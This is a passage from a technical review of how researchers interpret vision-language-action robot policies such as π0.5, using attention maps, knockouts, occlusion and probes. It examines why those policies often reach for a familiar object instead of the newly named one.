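In the original LIBERO scenes, an object's name and its current position usually lead the arm to the same place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these cues by swapping the positions of the requested object and another object. They recorded where π0.5 first closed its gripper in 200 episodes of five LIBERO-Object tasks. The table counts closures on the moved object, excluding those that another task's training position could explain.

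| Blocked attention | Closures on the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Images to instruction | 0 |
| Actions to instruction | 64 |

The second knockout also nearly halved the number of times the gripper closed at the object's old position. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the instruction guides the arm to the object through the image tokens but pulls the arm to the object's training position through the direct route. The pull does no harm in the original scenes, and reaches still succeeded in 199 of 200 episodes there with the direct route blocked.

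This is better evidence than a drop in success, because damaging a network would be unlikely to make it find a moved object more often. The researchers then built a correction that strengthens the first route and suppresses the second while the policy generates its movements. On the LIBERO-PRO version of this test, the correction raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8%.

The same study also measured attention from the instruction to the image. In π0.5, when a wine bottle was moved, the share of attention from the bottle's word in the instruction to its new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine objects, the moved object received 6.4 times as much attention as an average image patch. In π0, an earlier policy from the same family, the moved object received about as much attention as an average patch. Neither knockout made π0 reach for moved objects.

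The action-to-image measurement was less informative. Blocking the direct route more than doubled π0.5's reaches, but the action tokens' attention to the moved object, measured relative to the average patch, hardly changed. This relative score would not show an increase in attention to the whole image. The change in behaviour could also have come entirely from removing the old position's influence.

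### Hiding objects and changing words

Shi and colleagues checked their maps by covering parts of the camera image. They painted each region either the background colour, which removes it almost completely, or black, which leaves its outline. The table shows the average drop in success rate across the four suites, in percentage points.

| Hidden region | Paint | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
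| Target objects | Background colour | 76.5 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| Target objects | Black | 45.9 | 16.3 | 47.3 |
| Gripper | Background colour | 52.9 | 52.3 | 3.1 |
| Gripper | Black | 6.7 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| Robot without gripper | Background colour | 7.0 | 46.5 | 5.0 |
| Background | Black | 25.3 | 30.0 | 27.1 |

Making the gripper black does little harm to π0.5 and OpenVLA, so they seem to rely more on its position than its appearance. OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs to see the gripper, probably because it receives the robot's state as a separate input. X-VLA, another policy in the study, still completed 94.2% of LIBERO-Object episodes when the target was painted in the background colour, presumably by relying on the rest of the scene or on remaining traces of the object.

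On LIBERO-Long, where attention scores are also available, hiding the task objects reduced π0.5's performance by 75.0 points, hiding the gripper reduced it by 66.6, and hiding the rest of the arm reduced it by 22.4. Peak-hit rates rank these regions in the same order. Attention mass does not, because the gripper and the rest of the arm receive almost equal shares. For OpenVLA, hiding any of the three regions reduced performance by 44 to 49 points, although its peak-hit rates ranged from 0.33 to 0.50. How well attention predicts the effect of hiding a region therefore depends on both the attention score used and the policy.

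The researchers also changed the named object in seven LIBERO-Long instructions. The success rate changed by 10 percentage points or less in three cases, fell to 30% in three, and rose from 75% to 100% in one. They take this as a sign that policies often continue with the original task. A lower success rate shows that the new words had some effect, but not that the robot tried to reach the new object.

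### Attention at different depths

Averaging attention over layers would hide any change from layer to layer in what the action tokens attend to. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *EWAM*, studied such a change in a policy they built from three parts: one processes the instruction and current image, one predicts future video, and one generates actions. In each of the 30 layers, action tokens can attend to all three parts, while the other tokens attend only within their own part.

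The researchers measured the share of attention that action tokens give to each source $m$ in layer $l$,

$$R_l^m = \frac{\sum_{q}\sum_{k \in \mathcal K_m} \alpha_{qk}^{(l)}}{\sum_{q}\sum_{k} \alpha_{qk}^{(l)}},$$

where $q$ runs over the action tokens, $k$ over the tokens they can attend to, and $\mathcal K_m$ contains the tokens of source $m$. They averaged the results over one sequence from each of 50 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. In the first ten layers, 75.4% of the attention goes to the vision-language tokens. In the last ten, 59.5% goes to other action tokens. In between, attention to the current image falls and attention to the predicted future rises, and the second overtakes the first at a median depth of layer 13.

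The training objective does not specify this order. After 50 training steps, action tokens attended to the current image at every depth. The order emerged gradually after that, although the researchers tracked this in only one training run and one sequence.

They then blocked each source in a trained policy that normally succeeds in 92.8% of episodes. "Video" in the table covers both observed and predicted frames.

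| Layers | Blocked source | Share of attention | Success when blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Vision-language tokens | 75.4% | 76.5% |
| 0–9 | Video | 14.1% | 92.0% |
| 10–19 | Video | 24.3% | 0.3% |
| 20–29 | Video | 15.3% | 65.8% |

The interventions confirm that depth matters, but the share of attention blocked poorly predicts the harm. Blocking three quarters of the attention in the early layers did far less harm than blocking one quarter in the middle layers. Video receives almost the same share in the early and late layers, but blocking it lowered performance by 0.8 points in the early layers and 27.0 points in the late ones.

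The collapse from blocking video in the middle layers of an already trained model also doesn't mean that the tasks require video there, because a network can learn to do without it. When Wang and colleagues trained a new model without that access, it reached 78%, compared with 83% for the full model under the same conditions.

To test whether the content of the predicted future matters, the researchers replaced the keys and values of the future-frame tokens in layers 10 to 19 with those from another successful rollout of the same task. They did this only the first three times the policy computed a movement. Of 25 previously successful rollouts, 4 still succeeded.

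The clearest case is a task where the robot must pick up a bottle with its right or left arm, depending on which way the bottle faces. When its predictions were replaced with those from a right-arm rollout, the robot began with its right arm in all five trials. In the two trials where that was the correct arm, it missed the bottle at first and recovered once the replacement ended. It failed in the other three. The predicted future therefore influences which arm the robot uses and where it reaches. In the other four tasks, most rollouts failed, which could also happen if the borrowed predictions disrupted the network without steering it toward a particular movement.

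## How far does an attention weight measure what the policy uses?

The *EWAM* knockouts showed that the share of attention a source receives poorly predicts the harm from blocking it. This can happen because the attention weight is only one of several factors that determine what a token contributes.

### The vector behind the weight

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, merge a token's value vector and the matrix applied after it into one function $f$, so that the head's output for token $i$ is

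$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O ,$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ and the other letters are learned parameters. An attention map shows $\alpha_{ij}$ and leaves out $f(x_j)$. They propose measuring a token's contribution by the length $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$ instead.

In this invented example, an action token attends to three others.

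| Token attended to | Weight | $f(x)$ | Length of $f(x)$ | Weight × $f(x)$ | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker at the start of the text | 0.70 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.21, 0.28) | 0.35 |
| Patch showing the tomato sauce | 0.20 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.00 |
| The word "tomato" | 0.10 | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 0.20) | 0.20 |

The marker has 70% of the weight but only 23% of the summed lengths. The patch has 20% of the weight and 65% of the lengths.

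The same thing happens in BERT, an older language model. In its most variable head, the longest $f(x)$ was 13 times as long as the shortest. BERT's heads give a lot of weight to a separator token that marks the end of a passage, but $f(x)$ tends to be shorter where that weight is larger (rank correlation −0.69), so the separator contributes little. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that a German-to-English translation model's weighted lengths matched words across the two languages more accurately than its weights did. Jiang and colleagues use the weighted vectors to estimate how much instruction tokens contribute to the actions of two robot policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7.

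Lengths can mislead too, because they ignore direction. If a fourth token contributed (−0.60, −0.80), it would completely cancel the tomato-sauce patch's contribution, but both would still count as large contributors.

Knocking out a token with a small contribution can still change the output considerably, because blocking the token redistributes its attention weight to the other tokens. In the example, removing the marker changes the output from (0.81, 1.28) to (2.00, 3.33), a vector 2.6 times as long.

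### Tokens that carry other tokens' information

After a few layers, a patch's hidden state contains more than that patch. In π0.5, it can include information from the instruction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, blocked π0.5's action tokens from attending to any language tokens. In a separate test, they moved half of that attention to other tokens. The table shows success rates in per cent for versions of π0.5 that predict 10 or 50 movements at a time. Both versions executed ten movements before the next observation.

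| Movements predicted | Attention to language | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Unchanged | 99.1 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 90.4 |
| 10 | Blocked | 97.7 | 99.5 | 96.1 | 91.3 |
| 50 | Unchanged | 91.2 | 94.9 | 97.1 | 92.7 |
| 50 | Half moved | 94.8 | 96.7 | 89.6 | 92.1 |
| 50 | Blocked | 92.8 | 93.7 | 81.7 | 79.6 |

Wang and colleagues call the losses generally minor and infer that the visual tokens have already absorbed most of the linguistic information. The 10-movement version loses only 1.1 points on LIBERO-Goal, where the policy needs the instruction, which supports this inference and agrees with Shi and colleagues' knockout results.

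The researchers write that the absorption happened during training, but training cannot have stored the instruction for the current episode. The image tokens have to pick it up each time the backbone runs, and the experiment doesn't trace that transfer. The 50-movement version also lost 15.4 points on LIBERO-Goal and 13.1 on LIBERO-Long. Those losses could come from the missing words or from redistributed attention weight, since the first language token normally receives an unusually large share.

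Because image and instruction tokens mix information, a bright patch on the tomato sauce in an action-to-image map could be supplying the can's position, the instruction's wording or both, and the map looks the same in each case.

Wang and colleagues also found that all 50 action tokens in a chunk attend to nearly the same image and language tokens with nearly the same weights, which limits what attention maps can show about timing. They conclude that the later movements fail to adapt as the scene changes, though the policy has only one set of images when it computes the chunk. If the weights are the same, each head passes the same visual information to every action token, so any difference between the first movement and the last must come from the action tokens themselves.

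### Attention with nowhere useful to go

An attention head's weights must sum to one even when no token carries useful information. Trained networks often put the surplus weight on a few tokens, called attention sinks. In language models, a typical sink receives a lot of attention but has a small value vector and barely changes the output.

Wang and colleagues found that π0.5's action tokens also attend strongly to the first and last action tokens of the chunk. They call these tokens "radial action sinks" and suggest that the sinks anchor the movements in between. Their method, AutoHorizon, treats this attention as a sign of how far ahead the policy can predict reliably, and limits execution to that much of each chunk. It reached success rates of 92.1 to 98.0% on the four LIBERO suites.

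However, the researchers also ran π0.5 with fixed horizons, using the whole numbers just below and above AutoHorizon's average horizon. The better of the two came within 0.2 to 0.8 points of AutoHorizon on every suite. The attention pattern may therefore help in choosing a sensible average horizon, but there is little evidence that it follows the policy's confidence from one chunk to the next.

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) tested the endpoints of the action chunk in π0.5 on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. Masking or zeroing them changed the success rate by less than 4 points, and replacing them changed it by 3 to 7. Replacing two other action tokens, whose movements the robot executed, lowered it by 25 to 28 points. Attention to the endpoints depends on their position in the chunk, and their value vectors are active, unlike those of a language-model sink. The robot did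 not depend much on the endpoints, despite their high attention weights and active value vectors.

Sinks can also appear inside the camera image. Vision transformers tend to store information about the whole image in patches with little content, such as plain background. A bright corner in an attention map may therefore reflect where the network stores this information rather than what the corner shows, even if the policy uses the information.

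To redirect this attention, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge for household robots, adds eight learnable tokens per camera inside the vision encoder and further spare tokens in the backbone and action expert. It also gives every attention layer a virtual sink with a learnable value, so weight placed there returns a learned vector. In the rollout shown from the new model, the action tokens' attention follows the bag of popcorn that the robot reaches for. One picture can't establish how much each addition helped, and the team chose the numbers of extra tokens fairly arbitrarily.

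### Picking out the heads that matter

If one head in eight puts 80% of its weight on the can and the others put 2% each there, a map averaged over heads shows only about 12%. To find such heads, researchers often rank all the heads by how much attention they give the relevant part of an image, and study the highest-ranked ones.

In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) examined such rankings in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that does not control a robot. They varied the type of question, the images (comics or photographs) and the tokens whose attention they measured (the last token of the prompt, the words of the question or the generated answer). This gave 12 rankings, and they took the top 100 heads from each, about 9% of the model's heads.

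Rankings from two halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. Changing the images left a median of 84 in common, changing the type of question left 55, and changing the tokens left 49. Which heads are identified as a model's visual heads therefore depends heavily on where the researchers measured the attention.

To test whether the model depends on the heads, Kadir and Sonntag blocked the heads' attention to the image while the model answered a multiple-choice question about a photograph. They measured the fall in the probability of the correct answer and subtracted the fall for an unrelated photograph. The table shows the results for heads found with COCO photographs.

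| Heads blocked | Net fall in probability |
|---|---|
| Top 100 by attention from the words of a "find the object" question | 0.126 |
| Top 100 by attention from the last token of the same prompt | −0.002 |
| Top 100 by attention to the whole image | −0.002 |
| Random heads from the same layers as the first set, average of 250 sets | −0.001 |

The heads that attended most to the image were no more necessary than random ones.

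In a second test, the researchers forced each set of heads to attend to one picture in a grid of four and checked whether this steered the model's answer toward that picture. None of the 12 sets steered the answer better than random heads from the same layers. Individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, so comparing the chosen heads with only one random set can make them look excellent or useless. Two earlier studies of visual heads each used a single random set. The forcing was very strong, though, and a pilot suggests that some of the chosen heads may do better than random ones when the forcing is weaker.

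The details of these results may not carry over to robots. In Qwen3-VL, the necessary heads brought image information to the words of the question, and blocking them only at the last token had no effect, but π0.5's action tokens need direct attention to the images. The lesson about controls does carry over. Before concluding that π0.5 depends on the target-following head that Park and colleagues found, one would have to block that head and compare the effect with that of blocking many other heads in the same layer.

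### The dispute over text classifiers

In 2019, language-processing researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They studied much simpler networks than robot policies, mostly text classifiers with a recurrent layer and a single attention layer just before the output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared the attention weight on each word with two other measures of the word's importance: the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, and the change in the prediction when the word was deleted. It computed the gradients with the attention weights held fixed, so the gradients measure only the effect of the word's content. The attention weights often did not correlate with these two measures, although the measures agreed well with each other.

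Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights in trained networks, either by shuffling them or by searching for the most different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They often found such weights, and concluded that attention does not provide a meaningful explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first experiment convincing but not the second. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the attention weights separately for each text, whereas a trained network computes them with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. They had not shown that any network would produce the alternative weights. A classifier that reduces a 179-word film review to one number can also reach that number in many ways, so finding a second explanation does not make the first one wrong.

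Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several tests of whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions. In one, they replaced the learned weights with equal ones and retrained the network. On a news dataset, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights could explain little there. On predicting diabetes from hospital notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

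In another test, they trained a small network that processes each word separately, and gave it the weights for combining the words. The "adversarial" weights came from a network they had trained to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. The table gives F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
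| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped a network that had not produced them, so they were not arbitrary. The adversarial weights were worse than the original weights on three datasets but just as good on anaemia.

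Both sides' main findings hold. Learned attention contains information about which words matter, but it often disagrees with more direct measures of importance. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the attention weights in trained classifiers and measuring the effect. They found that attention "noisily predicts" importance and that rankings based on gradients often predict the effects better. The problem is probably harder in robot policies, because these classifiers have one attention layer that feeds almost directly into the output, while a policy has many layers in which information can mix.

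### Weighting attention by gradients

A gradient measures how much an output would change if an attention weight rose slightly. Multiplying the weight by its gradient accounts for factors the weight alone omits, including the value vector and the effect of later layers, at least for small changes.

Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, adapted this idea to policies that generate movements by flow matching. They tested it on Evo-1, a small VLA whose action generator takes 32 denoising steps. Their method first adds up the squared size of the generator's output over all the steps,

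$$\phi = \sum_{t} \lVert f_\theta(Z_t, C, t) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $f_\theta$ is now the action generator, $Z_t$ holds the partly denoised movements and $C$ the image, text and robot-state tokens. For a head with attention weights $A$, it then computes

$$\Gamma = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial A} \odot A\right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and the ReLU drops negative products. The method combines heads and layers, giving more influence to those with strong gradients and to later layers, and averages over the denoising steps. It also traces relevance through the attention layers of the backbone, which partly allows for mixing between tokens. The final map combines the two parts, with 90% of the weight on the backbone.

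One weakness is that $\phi$ measures the size of the output, so a patch that makes the arm go left instead of right without changing that size would have almost no gradient, however much the robot depends on it.

To evaluate the maps, Agrawal and colleagues had the robot act with the highest-ranked patches hidden, or with only those patches visible. They re-ranked the patches at every observation. The comparison method averages raw attention over either the early layers or all layers. The table shows percentage success rates on LIBERO and on Meta-World, a simulated benchmark with 50 tasks. A good ranking gives low success when its top patches are hidden and high success when only those patches remain.

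| Test | Random patches | Raw attention, early layers | Raw attention, all layers | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, 10% hidden | 65.8 | 35.4 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, 30% hidden | 49.2 | 17.0 | 30.6 | 6.6 |
| Meta-World, only 30% kept | 12.6 | 22.8 | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO, 10% hidden | 84.5 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO, 30% hidden | 80.5 | 1.2 | 12.8 | 5.2 |
| LIBERO, only 30% kept | 4.8 | 56.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
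| LIBERO, only 70% kept | 80.0 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 86.0 |

GRAF-VLA is much better than plain attention on Meta-World. On LIBERO, plain attention from the early layers is better when the experiment hides or keeps only a few patches, even though Agrawal and colleagues tuned GRAF-VLA's settings on both benchmarks and did not tune the attention method. The tuning used different random seeds from the final test.

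Attention from the early layers beats attention averaged over all layers in every row of the table. Mixing of information between patches would explain this, because an early hidden state still mostly represents its own patch. Agrawal and colleagues emphasise instead that GRAF-VLA does well on Meta-World while favouring later layers, which suggests that gradients can recover useful information from those layers.

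The researchers also measured how much hiding patches changed the predicted action at a single step, without letting the robot act on the change. By this measure, raw attention did slightly better on LIBERO, and the two methods were close on Meta-World. A large change in one prediction evidently does not always make the robot fail.

GRAF-VLA's maps also highlight image corners unrelated to the task, probably because of the storage patches described above. In one rollout of "put the bowl on the plate", the most relevant word at the start was "bowl", but the most relevant part of the image was a bottle.

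### Hiding parts of the image

Researchers can avoid attention weights altogether by changing the image and measuring how the action changes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, blur random sets of patches, run the policy on each altered image and compare the actions with the original action $a^*$. The score of patch $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} (1 - m_i^{(k)})\, \lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^* \rVert^2 ,$$

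where $N$ is the number of altered images, $p$ is the probability of leaving a patch unblurred, and $m_i^{(k)}$ is 0 if image $k$ has patch $i$ blurred and 1 if not. The score estimates the average change in the action when patch $i$ is blurred along with a random selection of others.

Suppose there are only three patches and $p = 0.5$.

| Altered image | Patches blurred | Squared change in action |
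|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can, wall | 9 |
| 2 | Can, milk | 9 |
| 3 | Milk, wall | 1 |
| 4 | None | 0 |

The can scores (9 + 9)/2 = 9, while the milk and the wall each score (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Most of the wall's score comes from the image in which the can was blurred too. The ranking is right, but a score of 5 doesn't mean that the wall has more than half the can's influence. With few altered images, an irrelevant patch could also outrank a relevant one by chance.

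*Embodied Interpretability* used 100 altered images per frame with a fine-tuned π0.5 and calculated what fraction of the most important tenth of the image was "nuisance", meaning background, lighting and objects unrelated to the task. Across 41 simulated tasks, each run with five random seeds, this fraction correlated at −0.77 with the success rate. The paper presents the fraction as a predictor of how well a policy generalises.

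The correlation pools 18 training tasks with 23 new ones. π0.5 succeeded in 59% of trials on the training tasks, 29% on new tasks that resembled them and 17% on entirely new ones. If unfamiliar scenes both raise the nuisance fraction and cause failures, the correlation could be strong even if reliance on the background causes no failures.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their maps with attention. They altered the nuisance regions in 1,000 episodes and measured how strongly the change in each map correlated with the change in the action. For three kinds of alteration, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for their maps and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention.

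This comparison is less fair to attention than it looks. The attention scores come from the last layer of the vision encoder, which doesn't receive the instruction or the action tokens, so the result doesn't apply to action-to-image attention maps. The paper's own maps are computed from changes in the action, which gives them an advantage in a test of how well maps track those changes. They also take much longer to compute, at 5.18 seconds per frame compared with 0.079 seconds for running the policy once.

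### Landmarks on a route

When a robot follows directions, it is clearer what its policy should look at. In *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) collected 7,228 moments when an instruction names a visible landmark, such as "the black chair". For eight navigation policies, they made maps from attention, gradients and the product of the two. They counted a map as highlighting the landmark if it put more weight there than on at least about 95% of same-shaped areas elsewhere in the image.

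The maps identified the landmark in 11.4 to 65.4% of cases, depending on the policy, the method and whether the map covered current or earlier images, compared with about 5% expected by chance. But many of the comparison areas must have been wall or floor, so a preference for conspicuous objects in general could explain much of the difference.

If policies relied on the landmark, the maps should highlight it more often when the policy chose an acceptable action. Only 2 of 60 comparisons supported this, both from gradient maps of one policy, StreamVLN. The direction of the association could also depend on the method. For Uni-NaVid, another policy, it was slightly positive with gradients but negative with attention and with the product.

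Sun and colleagues then painted over the landmark with the average colour of the rest of the image, and did the same to an area of equal size and shape elsewhere. Painting over whole images changed the output in all 23 configurations tested, but painting over the landmark changed it more than painting over the other area in only 6. The painted-over landmark kept its outline, so some policies may still have recognised it.

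Finally, they checked whether a policy reacted more to losing the landmark when its map had weighted the landmark more heavily. For maps computed as the product of attention and gradient, the rank correlations ranged from 0.016 to 0.182, with a median of 0.047. Many of these moments may not require the landmark, for example when the only way forward is along a corridor, which would keep the correlations low for any method. Even so, gradient weighting did not make the maps reliable here, in contrast to GRAF-VLA's results on Meta-World.

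### What a plain attention map can still show

An attention map accurately records how one head at one layer distributed its attention, and its low weights can be more informative than its high ones. In BERT's most variable head, the longest vector $f(x)$ was 13 times the length of the shortest, so a token with a hundredth of another's weight could not have contributed as much through that head. Its information might still have arrived through other tokens or at another layer.

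Comparing maps from the same head in two nearly identical scenes is also safer than interpreting one map, because sinks and fixed positional biases should appear in both and largely cancel out. In the *Seeing Is Not Reaching* experiments, when attention from the word for the wine bottle followed the bottle to its new position, some part of the policy had responded to the move, whether or not the arm then went to that position.

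Plain attention maps take little compute, and on LIBERO the early-layer maps were about as good as a gradient-based method at selecting patches that Evo-1 needed. A researcher can use such a map to choose which patches to hide or which heads to block, then compare the effect on the robot with the effect of many random choices of the same size.

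## If the goal is encoded, does the robot act on it?

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang and colleagues ran behavioural tests on two VLAs (π0.5 and GR00T N1.7) and two world-action models (FastWAM and LingBot-VA). They applied probes and attention measurements only to the VLAs, so for those two policies we can compare what the policy encodes with what the robot does.

### Same scene, different object

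The main test changes one noun in the instruction. Each of the ten scenes in LIBERO-Object contains six groceries and a basket, and in training each scene came with one instruction, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". The researchers kept the scene and the robot's starting position the same and named each of the other five groceries in turn. Every new instruction was feasible, required the same kind of movement to the same basket, and named an object that was the target of another training task.

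They recorded which object the arm clearly reached for and, separately, which task it completed. On a real robot, they used six scenes with the same six objects in different arrangements. The table shows percentages of trials.

| Policy | Went for named object | Went for original object | Completed named task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LIBERO-Object:** π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 | 11.5 | 69.5 |
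| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 | 0.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 | 1.3 | 84.4 |
| **Real robot:** π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 | 5.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 | 3.3 | 90.8 |

Learning to predict video did not help the world-action models follow the new instruction. The new noun had some effect on π0.5 even when it failed to redirect the arm. π0.5 completes 98.2% of LIBERO-Object episodes with the original instruction, but when the instruction named another object, it completed the original task in only about 80% of the trials in which it went for the original object.

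One possible reason the robot goes to the original object is that the new noun sends the arm to where the newly named object stood in training. In the LIBERO-Object training tasks, the target always stands in one of two fixed positions, so the original target may be in that same place and the arm may pick it up.

Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* by using five scenes where the named object's training position, its current position and the original target's position were all different. π0.5 first closed its gripper at the named object's training position in 157 of 200 episodes, at the original target in 36 and on the named object in 2. So in these scenes, π0.5 usually responded to the name but went to the wrong place. OpenVLA-OFT went to the original target in all 100 of its episodes.

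This is hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' result, in which at most 0.5% of π0.5's trials could have gone to a third object. The two groups may have used different fine-tuned versions of π0.5, and Jiang and colleagues tested every object in every scene, while the other group tested five selected pairs. Their 86.5% figure is good evidence that π0.5 usually fails to reach the named object, but it doesn't show that the name has no effect on where the arm goes.

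Other experiments confirm that the failure is common. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 new instructions for familiar LIBERO scenes, some involving objects absent from fine-tuning. π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of trials and the object from the original instruction in 65.6%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 4.7% and 83.6%.

Fang and colleagues also removed the original target from some of these scenes and repeated the same instructions. Averaged over three policies, contact with the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and task success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. Having fewer wrong objects to touch could by itself raise the contact rate slightly. But the doubling of success suggests that the policies could often have done the new task and that the familiar object drew them away from it.

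The training data seem to matter a great deal. In one of Fang and colleagues' real-robot experiments, π0.5 learned from 20 demonstrations to put a cup in a particular place. It succeeded at putting the same cup in a basket in 0 of 10 trials with no demonstrations of that task, 2 with one demonstration, and 8 with two. Picking the left of three identical cups improved less, from 0 to 4 of 10.

### When the scene leaves the task open

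Jiang and colleagues either replaced the object names in the instruction with random nouns or replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, built from templates such as "The [noun] fell off the [noun] and landed on the [noun]". Neither change would do harm if the policies ignored language altogether. The table shows how often, in per cent, each policy still completed the original task.

| Policy | Object: original | Object: random nouns | Object: random sentence | Goal: original | Goal: random nouns | Goal: random sentence |
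|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2 | 96.6 | 64.9 | 98.0 | 81.5 | 11.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5 | 94.4 | 52.8 | 97.5 | 75.2 | 4.0 |
| FastWAM | 100.0 | 92.6 | 87.0 | 97.0 | 49.0 | 4.8 |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6 | 83.4 | 49.2 | 97.2 | 61.4 | 12.0 |

On LIBERO-Goal, random sentences reduced all four policies to roughly the 10% expected from guessing, or below. Fang and colleagues found the same when they removed the instruction, with π0.5 scoring 10.2% and OpenVLA-OFT 10.0%. These policies therefore do get the task from language when the scene doesn't indicate it.

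On LIBERO-Object, random nouns barely affected π0.5, while random sentences cut its success by a third. The scene indicates the task in both cases, so a missing goal can't explain the difference. More likely, the random sentences disrupt the policy's computation because they are unlike any instruction in its fine-tuning data. A fall in success on this suite is evidence that the policy is sensitive to wording, but only weak evidence that it follows instructions.

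### How the instruction changes the predicted movement

The action lens tests whether a changed instruction affects the movement while the policy is still computing it. At layer $l$ of denoising step $s$, Jiang and colleagues apply the policy's own output layer to the hidden states of the action tokens. This gives a provisional direction $\hat V^{(s,l)}$, which they add to the partly denoised movement $X^{(s)}$ as the policy would:

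$$\hat A^{(s,l)} = X^{(s)} + \Delta_s \hat V^{(s,l)} ,$$

where $\Delta_s$ is the size of the step. They then measure how far this estimate is from the one under the original instruction,

$$D^{(s,l)} = \frac{1}{n} \lVert \hat A^{(s,l)}_{\text{changed}} - \hat A^{(s,l)}_{\text{original}} \rVert^2 ,$$

where $n$ is the number of values in the movement.

For each of the four policies, they recorded one successful LIBERO-Object rollout. Each time the policy computed a new chunk of movements, they repeated the computation with a different instruction but the same images, robot state and starting noise. The robot never executed these alternative movements.

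Naming an object that wasn't in the scene generally changed the estimate least. Naming another visible object changed it more, and a random sentence changed it most. The differences usually grew in later denoising steps, partly because each version continues from its own earlier steps, so small differences can accumulate.

The lens confirms that the changed words affect the action computation, at least in the one rollout examined for each policy. But $D$ measures only the size of the change, and following an instruction requires a change in the right direction. Suppose the original object is 10 cm ahead of the hand and the newly named one is 10 cm to its left. The table lists each movement as centimetres forward and centimetres left.

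| Instruction | Predicted movement | Squared change | Shift towards named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| New object named | (9, 1) | 2 | 0.1 |
| Random sentence | (7, −3) | 18 | 0 |

The random sentence causes nine times as much squared change, but none of that change brings the hand closer to following the new instruction. The last column uses a measure from *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026),

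$$E = \frac{(\tau_{\text{new}} - \tau_{\text{original}}) \cdot (\tau_{\text{reference}} - \tau_{\text{original}})}{\lVert \tau_{\text{reference}} - \tau_{\text{original}} \rVert^2} ,$$

where each $\tau$ is a path of the hand. A value of 1 means that the path has shifted all the way to the reference. That paper takes its reference from the policy's own response to the other instruction. In LIBERO-Object, that response usually leads to the wrong object, so a scripted reach for the named object would be a better reference.

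Fang and colleagues' method for improving instruction following gives some evidence about direction. The policy predicts one movement with the instruction and one without it, and the method exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}) .$$

With $\omega = 1.5$, π0.5 touched the named object in 40.5% of trials instead of 30.8%. This suggests that the instruction was already shifting the movement towards the named object, but not by enough. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 4.7% to 5.8%, even with $\omega = 3$.

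Exaggerating the instruction's effect can also make the robot less successful. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to π0.5 after moving the alphabet soup, successful reaches fell from 21 to 5 of 50. Most of the time, the gripper closed on the butter, which now stood where the soup had been in training. The instruction can therefore steer the gripper towards an object's training position as well as towards the object itself.

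A logit lens may also miss the signal that determines behaviour. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) studied a policy that has to choose between its left and right arms. The part of an internal signal that the lens can read accounted for only 13% of the signal's effect on that choice.

### Near-perfect probes for the named object

Jiang and colleagues next tested whether the new target could be decoded. They averaged the hidden states over the instruction tokens for each of the 60 combinations of scene and named object in LIBERO-Object and each of the 36 in the real-world scenes. A ridge probe at each layer then scored every possible object, and the highest-scoring object was the prediction. On held-out combinations, the probes identified the named object almost perfectly in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7.

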